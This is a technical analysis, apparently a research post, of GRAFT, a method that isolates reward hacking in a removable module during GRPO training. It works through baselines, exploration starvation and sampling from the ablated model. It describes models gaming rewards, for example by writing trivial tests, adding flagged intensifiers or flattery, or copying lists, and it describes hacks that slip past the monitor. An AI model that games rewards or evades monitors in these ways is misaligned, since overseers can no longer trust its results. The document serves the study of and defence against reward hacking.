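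The kept module still learns less from the full model's group, because it has fewer answers to learn from. The absolute advantages add up to 3.08 in the full model's group and 7.75 in the ablated model's. GRAFT divides the kept module's gradient by the number of rollouts in the whole batch, including the flagged ones, so nothing makes up for the missing answers. *Selective Rollout* (2026) measured a similar dilution in ordinary GRPO, where rollouts with zero advantage add nothing to the gradient but still count in the average. Cutting their share from about 40% to 28% made the gradient 1.16 times as large.

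The changed baseline also raises the advantage of each trivial test from +0.58 to +1.54, so the removable module learns hacks faster. It does nothing about undetected hacks. If a rollout had deleted the number check instead of giving the right sum, and the detector had missed it, that rollout would also have received +1.54.

### When hacks earn more than honest answers

In Countdown-Code, a hack earns the same reward as a right answer. In some of the toy environments of Ward and colleagues, it earns more. One of these, object_qa, asks short factual questions about household objects. A correct answer earns 1. On questions about colour, each different intensifier in the answer ("indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite") adds 0.1, up to a limit of 0.3. The monitor flags every intensifier except "indeed". For the question "What color is a banana?", the rewards include:

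| Answer | Reward | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes |

Suppose the full model answers "actually yellow" five times and "yellow" three times. All eight answers are correct, but the mean reward is 1.0625, so the three plain answers are slightly below average. Dividing by the small standard deviation, 0.048, gives them an advantage of −1.29. Only the plain answers update the kept module, so with the ordinary baseline it would only learn to make correct, honest answers less likely.

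The changed baseline compares the three plain answers only with each other. They all earned 1.0, so each has an advantage of zero. Training therefore no longer discourages these honest answers, but it doesn't reinforce them either.

A single undetected hack is enough to make training punish honest answers again. If one of the five hacks says "indeed" instead of "actually", the unflagged rewards are 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0. Their mean is 1.025, so each honest answer scores 0.025 below it.

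| Full model's group | Baseline | Each honest answer | Undetected hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 flagged hacks, 3 honest | Ordinary | −1.29 | none in the group |
| 5 flagged hacks, 3 honest | Changed | 0 | none in the group |
| 4 flagged hacks, 1 undetected, 3 honest | Ordinary | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| 4 flagged hacks, 1 undetected, 3 honest | Changed | −0.52 | +1.55 |

In the last two rows, the changed baseline punishes honest answers less but doubles the advantage of the undetected hack. The gap between them is 2.07 in both rows, because a baseline subtracts the same amount from every reward in the group. Changing it therefore cannot put an honest answer ahead of a hack that earned more.

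Sampling from the ablated model has the same limitation. If it gives eight plain correct answers, each gets an advantage of zero. If one of the eight contains "indeed", the other seven each get −0.38.

Wrong answers help honest ones by pulling the mean down. Suppose a share $h$ of the group hacks and earns $1 + g$, a share $w$ gives a wrong answer and earns 0, and the rest are honest and correct and earn 1. The mean reward is $1 + gh - w$, so the ordinary baseline punishes correct honest answers only when

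$$w < gh$$

In object_qa, with one intensifier per hack and five-eighths of the answers hacking, honest answers have a negative advantage only if wrong answers make up less than 6.25% of the group. Ward and colleagues used groups of 32 for these small models. With 20 hacks in such a group, honest answers have a negative advantage if fewer than two answers are wrong, zero advantage if two are, and a positive advantage if more are. Honest answers are therefore punished mostly late in training, once the model rarely gets the question wrong.

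In another toy environment, persona_qa, flattering phrases can add as much as 0.9 to the reward. At the same rate of hacking, the threshold for wrong answers rises to 56% of the group, but at most 37.5% can be wrong, so the ordinary baseline would give honest answers a negative advantage in every such group.

Two features of the toy experiments limit the damage. Hacking earns no reward on half of the prompts, so honest answers there do not compete with higher-reward hacks. The anchor steps also sample answers to the same questions from the ablated model and subtract 2 from the reward of any flagged answer. If the ablated model writes seven plain answers and one "actually yellow", the penalty lowers the hack's reward to −0.9 and the plain answers get an advantage of +0.38. These steps therefore train the kept module to prefer plain answers to flagged hacks, but not to answers that contain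 "indeed".

### Why the baseline matters once some rollouts are masked

In GRAFT, even a fixed baseline changes what the kept module learns, although a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer normally leaves the expected update unchanged.

The gradient $s(y) = \nabla_{\theta_{\text{kept}}} \log \pi_{\text{full}}(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the kept module to make answer $y$ more likely. Its average over the full model's answers is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, use this fact to show that the baseline normally doesn't affect the expected update, because subtracting $b$ from every reward changes that update by $b$ times zero.

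The kept module's update averages over unflagged answers only, and $s$ does not average to zero over those. Let $M(y)$ be 1 for a flagged answer and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the probability that the full model gives a flagged answer. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-M)\,s\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[M s\big] = -\nabla p$$

where the gradient is taken with respect to the kept module. The expected update with baseline $b$ is therefore

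$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-M)(r-b)\,s\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-M)\,r\,s\big] + b\,\nabla p$$

Raising the baseline by $d$ adds $d\,\nabla p$, which pushes the kept module towards flagged behaviour. This happens even though flagged rollouts never update the kept module directly. A higher baseline lowers the advantage of every unflagged answer, and making all of those less likely makes flagged answers more likely. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the update but not its direction for a given prompt.)

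Blocking a rollout has the same effect on the kept module as giving it an advantage of zero, as if its reward had equalled the baseline. In the Countdown-Code group, with the ordinary baseline, each blocked trivial test counts as if it had scored 0.75. The honest attempts scored 1/3 on average, so the kept module moves towards trivial tests. With the changed baseline, a trivial test counts as 1/3, the same as the average honest attempt, so the kept module no longer moves towards trivial tests.

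The formula can also be rearranged to separate two effects. If $\mu_u$ is the average reward of unflagged answers, the expected update is

$$(1-p)\,\nabla \mu_u + (b - \mu_u)\,\nabla p$$

The first term improves the unflagged answers, and the second changes how often the model gives flagged ones. The value of $b$ determines what the second term does:

- **No baseline** ($b = 0$): The second term is $-\mu_u \nabla p$, which pushes the kept module away from flagged behaviour. This is what would happen if the developers set the reward of every flagged answer to zero, so the monitor would again be part of the reward.
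- **Changed baseline** ($b = \mu_u$): The second term disappears.
- **Ordinary baseline:** The second term is $p(\mu_f - \mu_u)\nabla p$, where $\mu_f$ is the average reward of flagged answers. If hacks earn more than other answers, it pushes the kept module towards flagged behaviour, and the push grows as hacking becomes more common.

The first term shrinks as $p$ grows, which is the dilution described earlier. It also depends on the rewards of undetected hacks, because $\mu_u$ is the average reward of everything the monitor does not flag.

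A result from a different method supports this reasoning. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains only on answers that score above their group's average and blocks the rest. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the success rate is $q$, the paper shows that the expected update is $(1-q)\nabla q$ instead of $\nabla q$. The rule above gives the same update because it counts a blocked failure as $q$ instead of 0, which shrinks the gap between a success and a failure from 1 to $1-q$. With only two kinds of answer, blocking one changes the size of the update but not its direction. GRAFT has at least three kinds (flagged hacks, right answers and wrong answers), so the direction can change too.

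### Does the change leave the learned policy the same?

Ward and colleagues say the changed baseline improves the optimisation "without changing the policy which is learned in expectation". They rely on the standard result that policy gradients do not depend on the baseline, but note that it holds only approximately in their case because each unflagged rollout's own reward is part of its baseline. The derivation above points to a more serious exception, since once flagged rollouts are blocked, the kept module's update does depend on the baseline.

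Their claim can still be roughly right about the full model. Flagged rollouts count double in the removable module's update, so by the same algebra, raising the baseline by $d$ changes that module's expected update by $-d\,\nabla p$, where the gradient is with respect to the removable module. This change has the opposite sign to the one in the kept module. If the two modules influence the answers equally strongly, an assumption that also justifies the doubling, the two effects cancel while both modules are switched on.

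A small model makes this concrete. Suppose each module stores one number for each kind of answer, and the full model adds the two modules' numbers together and converts the totals into probabilities with the usual softmax function. The probabilities are currently 5/8 for a trivial test, 1/8 for a right answer and 2/8 for a wrong one, as in the Countdown-Code group. The expected updates, before dividing by the standard deviation, are:

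| | Trivial test | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept module, ordinary baseline | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| Kept module, changed baseline | 0 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Removable module, ordinary baseline | +0.21 | +0.01 | −0.23 |
| Removable module, changed baseline | +0.31 | −0.02 | −0.29 |
| Both modules together, either baseline | +0.31 | +0.06 | −0.38 |

The full model changes in the same way with either baseline, but the baseline determines which module stores the change. With the ordinary baseline, the kept module learns to favour trivial tests about twice as strongly as right answers, and would still do so after the developers delete the removable module. With the changed baseline, only the removable module learns to favour trivial tests.

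So the claim holds approximately for the full model but fails for the ablated model, which is what users get. If this analysis is correct, both the changed baseline and the blocked gradients help separate the hacks from the rest of the learning. However, the small model is much simpler than a real network, where the two modules' contributions will not match as closely.

Nobody has published a direct test. Ward and colleagues say they found the negative total undesirable for stable performance in the ablated model, but they report no figures from a run with the ordinary baseline, so it is unclear how much of GRAFT's success depends on the change.

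#### Evidence from other training methods

Research on ordinary GRPO gives some indirect support for keeping the total at zero. *ASymPO* (2026) describes the balance between positive and negative advantages as stabilising GRPO, and links training instability to losing that balance. When YSS and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3-3B on maths problems using only answers with negative advantages, it learned quickly at first and then collapsed. Training only on answers with positive advantages was stable and did about as well as training on both. With the ordinary baseline, GRAFT's kept module would still receive some positive advantages, so its training would be less extreme than the run that collapsed.

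The closest match to GRAFT's formula comes from Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*. They had a model write 32 answers to each maths problem in four subgroups, each following a different solution strategy. They then moved the baseline of each answer part of the way from the group's mean to its subgroup's mean:

$$b = \text{group mean} + \lambda \times (\text{subgroup mean} - \text{group mean})$$

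As in GRAFT, they divided by the standard deviation of the whole group. GRAFT's rule for unflagged rollouts corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. For flagged rollouts, the baseline moves away from their mean, so $\lambda$ is negative (−5/3 in the Countdown-Code group).

Small shifts in either direction helped slightly. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the share of AIME 2024 competition problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 65.6% to 66.4% with $\lambda = 0.3$, and to 69.1% with $\lambda = -0.3$. Larger shifts mostly did worse. On another competition, HMMT 2025, $\lambda = -0.7$ lowered the same measure from 32.5% to 26.0%. The gains from small shifts are measured against a version of GRPO with strategy prompts, which did no better than ordinary GRPO on any of the four competitions. Zhou and colleagues tried no shift larger than 0.7 and blocked no gradients, so their results provide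 little evidence about whether GRAFT's larger shifts are harmful.

Work on off-policy training has found the same dependence on the baseline for a related reason. Importance weights keep the average of $s$ at zero, but developers usually clip or mask extreme weights, which makes it nonzero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that, once weights are clipped, a negative baseline discourages the model from raising probabilities far above the sampling policy's, while a positive one encourages it. Cao and colleagues find that a constant shift can make the model more cautious about answers rare in the data.

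*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains that lowering the baseline below the group's mean adds a term that makes the model imitate the sampled answers. GRAFT can be understood the same way. Lowering the baseline by 0.42 gives every unflagged answer an equal extra push, right or wrong. This push would cancel out on average if it applied to all of the model's own answers. Because it applies only to the unflagged ones, the kept module learns to imitate them, and this counteracts the pull towards trivial tests.

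However, the remedies from off-policy training may not work in GRAFT. Han and Hu want an update that stays the same if every reward rises by the same amount, and they show that subtracting the ordinary group mean achieves this when each answer has a single weight. Subtracting that mean would do the same in GRAFT, but the update would still push the kept module towards flagged hacks.

### Small groups and the scaling term

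The changed baseline depends on the number of unflagged rollouts, which can be very small when the full model hacks often.

If only one rollout is unflagged, the baseline is that rollout's own reward, so its advantage is zero and the kept module learns nothing from the group, whether the answer was right or wrong. In a group of seven trivial tests and one wrong answer, the ordinary baseline gives the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65 and each trivial test +0.38. The changed baseline gives the wrong answer zero and each trivial test +3.02. The removable module's update then depends heavily on the single honest attempt, because if that attempt had been right, all eight rewards would have been 1 and neither module would have learned anything.

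If the monitor flags every rollout, there are no unflagged rewards to average, so GRAFT falls back to the mean of the whole group. The kept module again learns nothing. If the hacks' rewards differ, the removable module learns to produce the hacks with higher rewards more often.

Larger groups have a milder version of the same problem, because each unflagged rollout still pulls the baseline towards its own reward. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed this effect while training language models to write fast code for graphics processors over several rounds of revision. Some rollouts dropped out, so the baseline averaged only the valid ones. With $n$ valid rollouts, the expected gradient is multiplied by $1 - 1/n$.

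Han and Hu note that the learning rate can absorb this factor in ordinary GRPO, where the group size is fixed. In GRAFT, $n$ is the number of unflagged rollouts, which varies between groups. The highest rate of trivial tests in the Countdown-Code runs was 38%. At that rate, a group of 16 has about ten unflagged rollouts on average, and their advantages shrink by about 10%. With three unflagged rollouts, they shrink by a third. Ward and colleagues point out that the advantages of flagged rollouts do not shrink, because their rewards are not part of the baseline. The full model therefore learns flagged hacks slightly faster than other answers with the same reward, and the difference grows as hacking becomes more common.

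Liu and colleagues remove the shrinkage by comparing each rollout with the average of the others. GRAFT could do the same for its unflagged rollouts, but not when there is only one, because there would be nothing to compare it with.

A baseline averaged from few rollouts is also noisy. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the mean of eight rewards of 0 or 1 has a standard error of up to 0.18. With three rewards, the standard error can reach 0.29, almost as large as the baseline of 1/3 in the Countdown-Code example.

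GRAFT still divides by the standard deviation of all the rewards, including those of flagged rollouts. This made little difference in the first example, where using only the unflagged rewards would have changed the right answer's advantage from +1.54 to +1.41. It matters more when hacks fill most of the group. With 14 trivial tests, one right answer and one wrong answer, nearly all the rewards are 1 and the standard deviation is only 0.24. The two honest attempts get advantages of +2.07 and −2.07, about twice what they would get if GRAFT used only their own rewards. These larger advantages partly make up for how few honest attempts there are.

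The effect can also go the other way. In the object_qa group with four flagged hacks, one "indeed" and three plain answers, if one of the flagged hacks says "actually green" instead of "actually yellow", its low reward raises the standard deviation from 0.048 to 0.32. The advantage of each plain answer changes from −0.52 to −0.08, and that of the undetected hack falls from +1.55 to +0.23. The kept module's update becomes more than six times smaller, even though the flagged answer contributes nothing to that module's gradient.

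Ward and colleagues do not explain why they kept the shared standard deviation. One benefit is that it keeps flagged and unflagged rollouts on the same scale, so two answers in a group with the same reward always have the same advantage. Separate scales would let the monitor's flags change how quickly the full model learns each kind of answer, an effect the doubled gradient is meant to prevent.

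## When honest answers stop being sampled

A model trained by reinforcement learning can only learn from answers it writes. If the full model hacks on nearly every rollout, the groups contain almost no honest answers for the kept module to learn from, whatever baseline the developers use. This is exploration starvation, in which a behaviour appears too rarely for training to reinforce it. Deleting the removable module afterwards takes away the hacks, but the kept module will still have had little practice at answering honestly.

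Hacks can also become too rare. If the ablated model generates the rollouts and seldom hacks, the removable module has little to learn from.

### How hacks take over

A model with only two options shows how this happens. On each rollout, the model either hacks, with probability $h$, or makes an honest attempt. A single number $z$, called the logit, sets the probability:

$$h = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

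A hack always earns 1. An honest attempt earns 1 if it is right, which happens with probability $s$, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then $h + (1-h)s$, and a plain policy gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\Delta z = \eta\,(1-s)\,h(1-h), \qquad \Delta h \approx \eta\,(1-s)\,h^2(1-h)^2$$

The factor $1-s$ is there because a right answer earns as much as a hack, so hacks become more common only because some honest attempts fail. The factor is 0.4 at a solve rate of 60% and 0.2 at 80%. If the model gets good at the task quickly enough, it has little left to gain from hacking. This may help explain why trivial tests never exceeded 38% of the full model's rollouts in GRAFT's Countdown-Code runs, though Ward and colleagues did not test the idea.

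The other factors make $h$ grow slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in between. If $h$ takes 100 steps to rise from 5% to 50%, it takes another 100 to reach 95%, and then about 335 more to reach 99%.

Nothing in this model brings $h$ back down, because hacks never earn less than honest attempts. If the developers notice the problem and stop rewarding hacks, bringing $h$ back to 50% with a solve rate of 60% takes about 67 steps from 95%, 290 steps from 99% and 2,700 steps from 99.9%. Recovery depends on honest successes, and near $h = 1$ the model hardly ever produces one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which increases the weight of each rare success by a factor of up to about 3.9 in a group of 16. But once most groups contain no honest answer, progress is still proportional to the share of honest answers.

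A more general result leads to the same conclusion. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied how any measurable trait of a model's answers spreads during training. They write $\omega$ for an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before, and show that the average level of a trait changes by the covariance of $\omega$ with the trait. Evolutionary biologists know this as the Price equation. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as being a hack, it simplifies to

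$$\Delta h = h(1-h)\,\big(\bar\omega_{\text{hack}} - \bar\omega_{\text{honest}}\big)$$

where each $\bar\omega$ is an average over answers of that kind. If every answer is a hack, or none is, the change is zero. Soubki and colleagues found the same in a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where a trait that no answer displayed could neither rise nor fall, even if it went along with high reward.

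They also tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained on arithmetic questions with hints. The equation closely tracked how much wrong hints swayed the model's answers. But calculating $\omega$ requires the model from after the update, so the equation can explain a change but not predict it from the rewards alone. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

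The starting share of a behaviour therefore matters a great deal. The research group Geodesic built a toy model of how starting behaviour affects later training, and calls one such effect "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

### The chance that a group is useful

The kept module can run out of useful groups well before honest answers vanish. Suppose that the monitor flags every hack. GRAFT then compares unflagged answers only with each other, so the kept module learns from a group only if it contains both an honest success and an honest failure. In a group of $n$ rollouts, the probability of this is

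$$1 - \big(1-(1-h)s\big)^n - \big(1-(1-h)(1-s)\big)^n + h^n$$

The second term is the chance of no honest success and the third the chance of no honest failure. Groups made up entirely of hacks fall under both, so the last term adds them back once. With a solve rate of 60%, the formula gives:

| Share of hacks | Group of 16 | Group of 32 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
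| 38% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 64% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 29% | 63% | 91% |
| 95% | 10% | 29% | 62% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 2% | 7% |

At the 38% rate of trivial tests in Countdown-Code, nearly every group was still useful, so exploration starvation was not a serious problem there. It becomes serious at much higher rates, and then worsens quickly. When honest answers are very rare, the probability that a group is useful is roughly $n(n-1)s(1-s)(1-h)^2$, so halving the share of honest answers leaves about a quarter as many useful groups.

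The formula treats every prompt as equally difficult. Real prompts vary in difficulty, and those the model almost always or almost never solves stop producing useful groups sooner.

### Evidence from GRAFT

#### A sorting task that the model never learned

The clearest case of starvation is a harder version of the toy environment called sort, in which SmolLM2-135M has to put a list of 4 to 11 numbers in order. The reward is the share of correct positions. On half of the prompts, the model also earns a bonus for copying the list in its original order. Copying 2 8 5 1 9, for example, gets two of the five positions right by accident, which earns 0.4, and the bonus adds 0.6, for a total of 1, the same as for sorting the list perfectly.

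In the original version, prompts without the bonus end with an instruction to reply with only the sorted list, so the model can learn to sort when the instruction is present and copy when it is absent. Ward and colleagues removed the instruction for the harder version, so the only remaining sign that a prompt offered no bonus was that its largest number came first.

Despite this, the model copied the list on every kind of prompt and never learned to sort. Sorting every list would have earned more reward overall, since copying a list such as 9 2 5 1 8 earns only 0.4. But training can reinforce sorting only when the model writes sorted lists, and it had stopped writing them.

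GRAFT could not overcome this problem because it leaves the reward unchanged. A reward penalty did slightly better because it made sorting useful on more of the prompts. Ward and colleagues add that a better monitor would solve the problem if developers used it to remove all reward for hacking.

Sort is an extreme case because an answer cannot be both a sorted list and a copy of an unsorted one. In object_qa, "actually yellow" is both a hack and a correct answer, so the full model can hack constantly and still practise the task. But the kept module does not get that practice, because the monitor flags the answer.

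#### Countdown-Code with prompts that rule out hacking

Ward and colleagues also made a version of Countdown-Code in which only half of the prompts allow hacking. The other half tell the model that only its expression counts and that the grader ignores changes to the test. Even a model that hacks whenever it can has to solve those problems honestly.

With this change, every method reached roughly the same solve rate in the clean environment, where hacking is impossible. Their solve rates had differed in the main experiment, where hacking was possible on every prompt. So much of that difference probably came from how much practice the model got at solving problems honestly under each method.

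#### Collapse without any intervention

With ordinary GRPO in the main experiment, training collapsed on two of the three seeds, and the clean solve rate fell far below the starting model's. A shortage of honest answers probably contributed, because these models wrote trivial tests on most rollouts. But that shortage should only stop a model from improving, so it doesn't seem to explain why these models became worse than the starting model.

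Training also lowered the three models' average scores on other tasks, from 60.5% to 44.6% on HumanEval and from 28.7% to 19.5% on LeetCode.

Two other causes could explain the decline. Ordinary GRPO sharply lowers the probability of a wrong honest answer in a group full of hacks, and without routing that update reaches all of the trainable parameters. The learning rate was also three times GRAFT's. The control that used GRAFT's learning rate but no routing matched GRAFT on the target task, so starvation alone probably doesn't explain the collapse.

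No one has measured how often starvation occurs in larger models. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note that their experiments cover only small models and simple monitors.

### When hacks are too rare

The Countdown-Code model starts with trivial tests in 2.0% of its rollouts. At that rate, a group of 16 rollouts has a 28% chance of containing at least one, and a round of 1,024 contains about 20.

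Those 20 are enough to start a feedback loop if the full model writes the rollouts. As the removable module learns from them, the full model writes more trivial tests in the next round, and at 38% a round contains almost 390. If the ablated model writes the rollouts, the removable module has no influence on the next batch, however well it learns to hack, so the number stays near 20 or falls. If the ablated model's rate dropped to 0.1%, a round would contain about one trivial test.

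The toy environment repeat_extra shows how much the feedback can amplify rare hacks. The model has to repeat a phrase exactly once, but on some prompts it earns a bonus for repeating it more than once. At the start, it repeated the phrase too many times in about 0.3% of answers, and the monitor would have missed two-thirds of those. With 512 rollouts from the full model per step, the monitor would have flagged about one hack every two steps. The full model still learned to hack, as it did in all six toy environments.

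GRAFT often still reduced hacking considerably when Ward and colleagues had the monitor flag only a random tenth of the hacks it could detect. But the full model wrote many hacks in those runs, and the unflagged ones also updated the removable module. An ablated model that rarely hacks would produce few of either kind, flagged or unflagged.

Developers could make hacks more common before reinforcement learning begins, as Khalifa and colleagues did with their worked examples. But this puts the tendency to hack into the original model's parameters, which remain after deployment.

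Another option is to train the removable module on stored hacks first, then freeze it and train the kept module. Ward and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B, using supervised training on existing coding transcripts, and found that GRAFT worked better. But supervised training has no sampling step, so the result is only weak evidence about whether training the removable module first would help in reinforcement learning.

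### Keeping honest answers in the groups

#### Prompts that cannot be hacked

The half-hackable version of Countdown-Code suggests that adding prompts without loopholes works well. If the model hacked in 95% of rollouts on prompts with loopholes and never on the others, about 55% of groups of 16 rollouts would be useful to the kept module, compared with 10% if every prompt had a loophole.

Developers have to be sure that these prompts are safe, which is difficult when they don't know all the possible hacks. The model also has to tell safe prompts apart from the others, or the hack will spread to both, as it did in sort. And with a fixed number of rollouts, every safe prompt replaces one that could have supplied hacks to the removable module.

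#### Larger groups

Raising the group size from 16 to 64 makes a group far more likely to be useful when hacks are common, but each prompt takes four times as many rollouts. With the same 64 rollouts at a hack rate of 95%, one large group gives the kept module 0.62 useful groups on average, and four small ones give it 0.41. At a hack rate of 38%, the large group gives it one useful group and the small ones give it almost four. Large groups are therefore a better use of the same rollouts only when hacks dominate. At 99%, even a group of 64 is useful only 7% of the time.

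GRPO's optional penalty for moving too far from a reference model can also stop hacks from filling every group, but it limits honest learning. Ward and colleagues used a small penalty in the toy environments.

#### Discarding groups with equal rewards

When every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group adds nothing to the update. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a popular remedy called dynamic sampling, which keeps generating answers until the batch is full of prompts that each have at least one success and one failure. Models trained this way reached the same performance sooner.

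The extra sampling can take a lot of compute. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, found equal rewards in 15.75% of ordinary GRPO groups. Dynamic sampling removed these groups and improved the results slightly, but it needed 1.866 times as many rollouts and lengthened each pass through the data by about 39.5%. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that papers often count only the steps in which the model learns, although there may be several times as many sampling steps.

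A more basic problem with dynamic sampling is that it counts hacks as successes. With a hack rate of 95% and a solve rate of 60%, 98% of rollouts earn the full reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the chance that a whole group succeeds as the success rate raised to the power of the group size, here $0.98^{16}$, or 72%. A developer who watched only the rewards would think the model had mastered the task.

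The remaining 28% of groups have unequal rewards, so dynamic sampling would keep them. But only 10% of all groups contain both an honest success and an honest failure, so most of the groups it keeps would train only the removable module.

Dynamic sampling could even make hacking spread faster. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that on prompts the model rarely solves, dynamic sampling strengthens the push away from wrong answers much more than the push towards right ones. By the same reasoning, the imbalance reverses when nearly every rollout earns the full reward. In the example, where nearly all the rewarded answers are hacks, dynamic sampling would make the average advantage of a rewarded answer 3.8 times what it is under ordinary GRPO and leave that of a wrong answer almost unchanged.

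Developers could instead keep only groups whose unflagged answers have different rewards. At a hack rate of 95%, they would need about ten times as many rollouts to fill a batch, and at 99% almost 190 times as many. This rule would also favour undetected hacks. It would discard a group of 15 flagged hacks and one wrong answer, but keep the same group if the monitor had missed the hacks. The monitor would then influence which hacks the full model learns, which GRAFT is designed to prevent.

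#### More answers to the same prompt

Discarding a whole group is wasteful when a few more samples might produce the missing answer. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for discarding hard prompts this way, and gives them more rollouts instead.

The saving can be large. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* calculates that a model with success rate $p$ needs $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ samples on average to produce both a success and a failure. If a share $h$ of the rollouts are hacks, each honest attempt takes $1/(1-h)$ rollouts on average, so the number needed for an honest success and an honest failure is

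$$\frac{1}{1-h}\left(\frac{1}{s(1-s)} - 1\right)$$

If 60% of honest answers are correct, getting at least one correct and one incorrect honest answer takes an average of about 5 rollouts at a hack rate of 38%, 63 at 95% and 317 at 99%. Sampling in groups of 16 and discarding each group until one contains both would take about 157 rollouts at 95% and 3,000 at 99%.

*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops once the model gives a correct answer. If every attempt fails, it replaces one of them with an earlier correct answer to the same prompt. With a hackable reward, the first hack would count as correct and end the search, so the stopping rule would have to ignore flagged answers. A stored answer could also be an undetected hack, which training would then reinforce each time it was reused. Reusing old answers would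 also make the update off-policy.

#### Partial penalties

A small penalty on flagged hacks reduces the reward advantage that causes honest answers to stop being sampled. In the two-option model, a penalty of $c$ changes the factor $1-s$ to $1-c-s$, so hacks become less frequent once $c$ exceeds $1-s$. The penalty must exceed 0.4 at a solve rate of 60% and 0.2 at 80%. A smaller penalty still slows the spread of hacks, which gives the model longer to learn the task.

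The cost is that even a small penalty favours undetected hacks, as reward penalties did in Countdown-Code.

Ward and colleagues suggest two compromises. Developers with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing. It would make sense to penalise only hacks that a monitor reliably catches in every form, since the model then has no undetected version to switch to. Developers with a single monitor could apply the penalty only in anchor steps, as in the toy environments.

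A third option is to leave the reward alone until the monitor flags more than roughly 70% of rollouts, and then add a penalty just large enough to stop the hack rate from rising. At a hack rate of 70%, about 83% of groups of 16 are still useful to the kept module. It is important to act before $h$ gets close to 1, because recovery from there is so slow. Ward and colleagues report no experiment with this kind of penalty on the full model's rollouts.

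## Sampling from the ablated model, alone or mixed with the full one

Developers deploy the ablated model, so training it on its own rollouts would directly improve the answers users receive. But it has no removable module to absorb the hacks, so whatever it learns from them stays. GRAFT therefore takes most of its rollouts from the full model and a few from the ablated one. The few come from anchor steps, which use tasks where hacking is impossible or flagged hacks are penalised.

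### Why the deployed model needs practice on its own answers

A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so when the full model writes the rollouts, the kept module is trained only to continue text that the full model began. Suppose the removable module has learned to check a sum before the model writes it into solution.py. The kept module then learns to fill in the file after a check. Once the developers delete the removable module, the checks disappear, and the kept module has to continue from unchecked reasoning, which was rare in its training.

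Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert, have long known about this problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a learner trained only on the expert's behaviour sees only the situations the expert gets into. Its first mistake may put it in a situation the expert never faced, where it makes more mistakes.

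Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the learner goes wrong on 0.1% of them while it is on the expert's path. If it could return to the path immediately, it would make 0.1 mistakes per attempt on average. If it never returns, every later step is also wrong, and the average rises to about 5. In the worst case, the average number of mistakes grows in proportion to $T^2\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the expert's path.

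Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Let the expert perform the task, and train a first learner to copy it.
2. Let the learner perform the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add the expert's choices to the data, train a new learner on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

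For one of the learners this produces, the total cost $J$ satisfies

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate any single learner could achieve across all the situations collected, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When mistakes are easy to recover from, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$.

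DAgger also allows a mixture. In step 2, the expert can choose a share of the actions, because early learners get into situations that a better learner would never meet. The guarantee requires the expert's average share to shrink towards zero over the rounds, whereas GRAFT keeps its mixture fixed throughout a run. By analogy, GRAFT might work better if it started with few anchor steps, while the full and ablated models are almost identical, and added more as they diverge, but Ward and colleagues did not test this.

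#### How far the comparison holds

Later work suggests that copying an expert without DAgger's extra rounds is less risky than the quadratic bound implies. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses learners trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. It shows that when the expert always chooses the same action in the same situation, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's can grow only linearly with the number of steps. Letting the learner act during training cannot improve on this without further assumptions.

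However, their main results assume that the learner can reproduce the expert exactly. The ablated model lacks half the added parameters, and developers don't want it to reproduce a full model that hacks.

The quadratic bound applies when the model can lose reward at every step. Countdown-Code gives one pass-or-fail reward for the whole answer, so an error can lose at most that one reward, and the classical bound becomes $T\varepsilon$. This bound is still weak for long answers. With an error rate of 0.1% per token, it reaches 1 for a 1,000-token answer, which allows the model to lose the entire reward.

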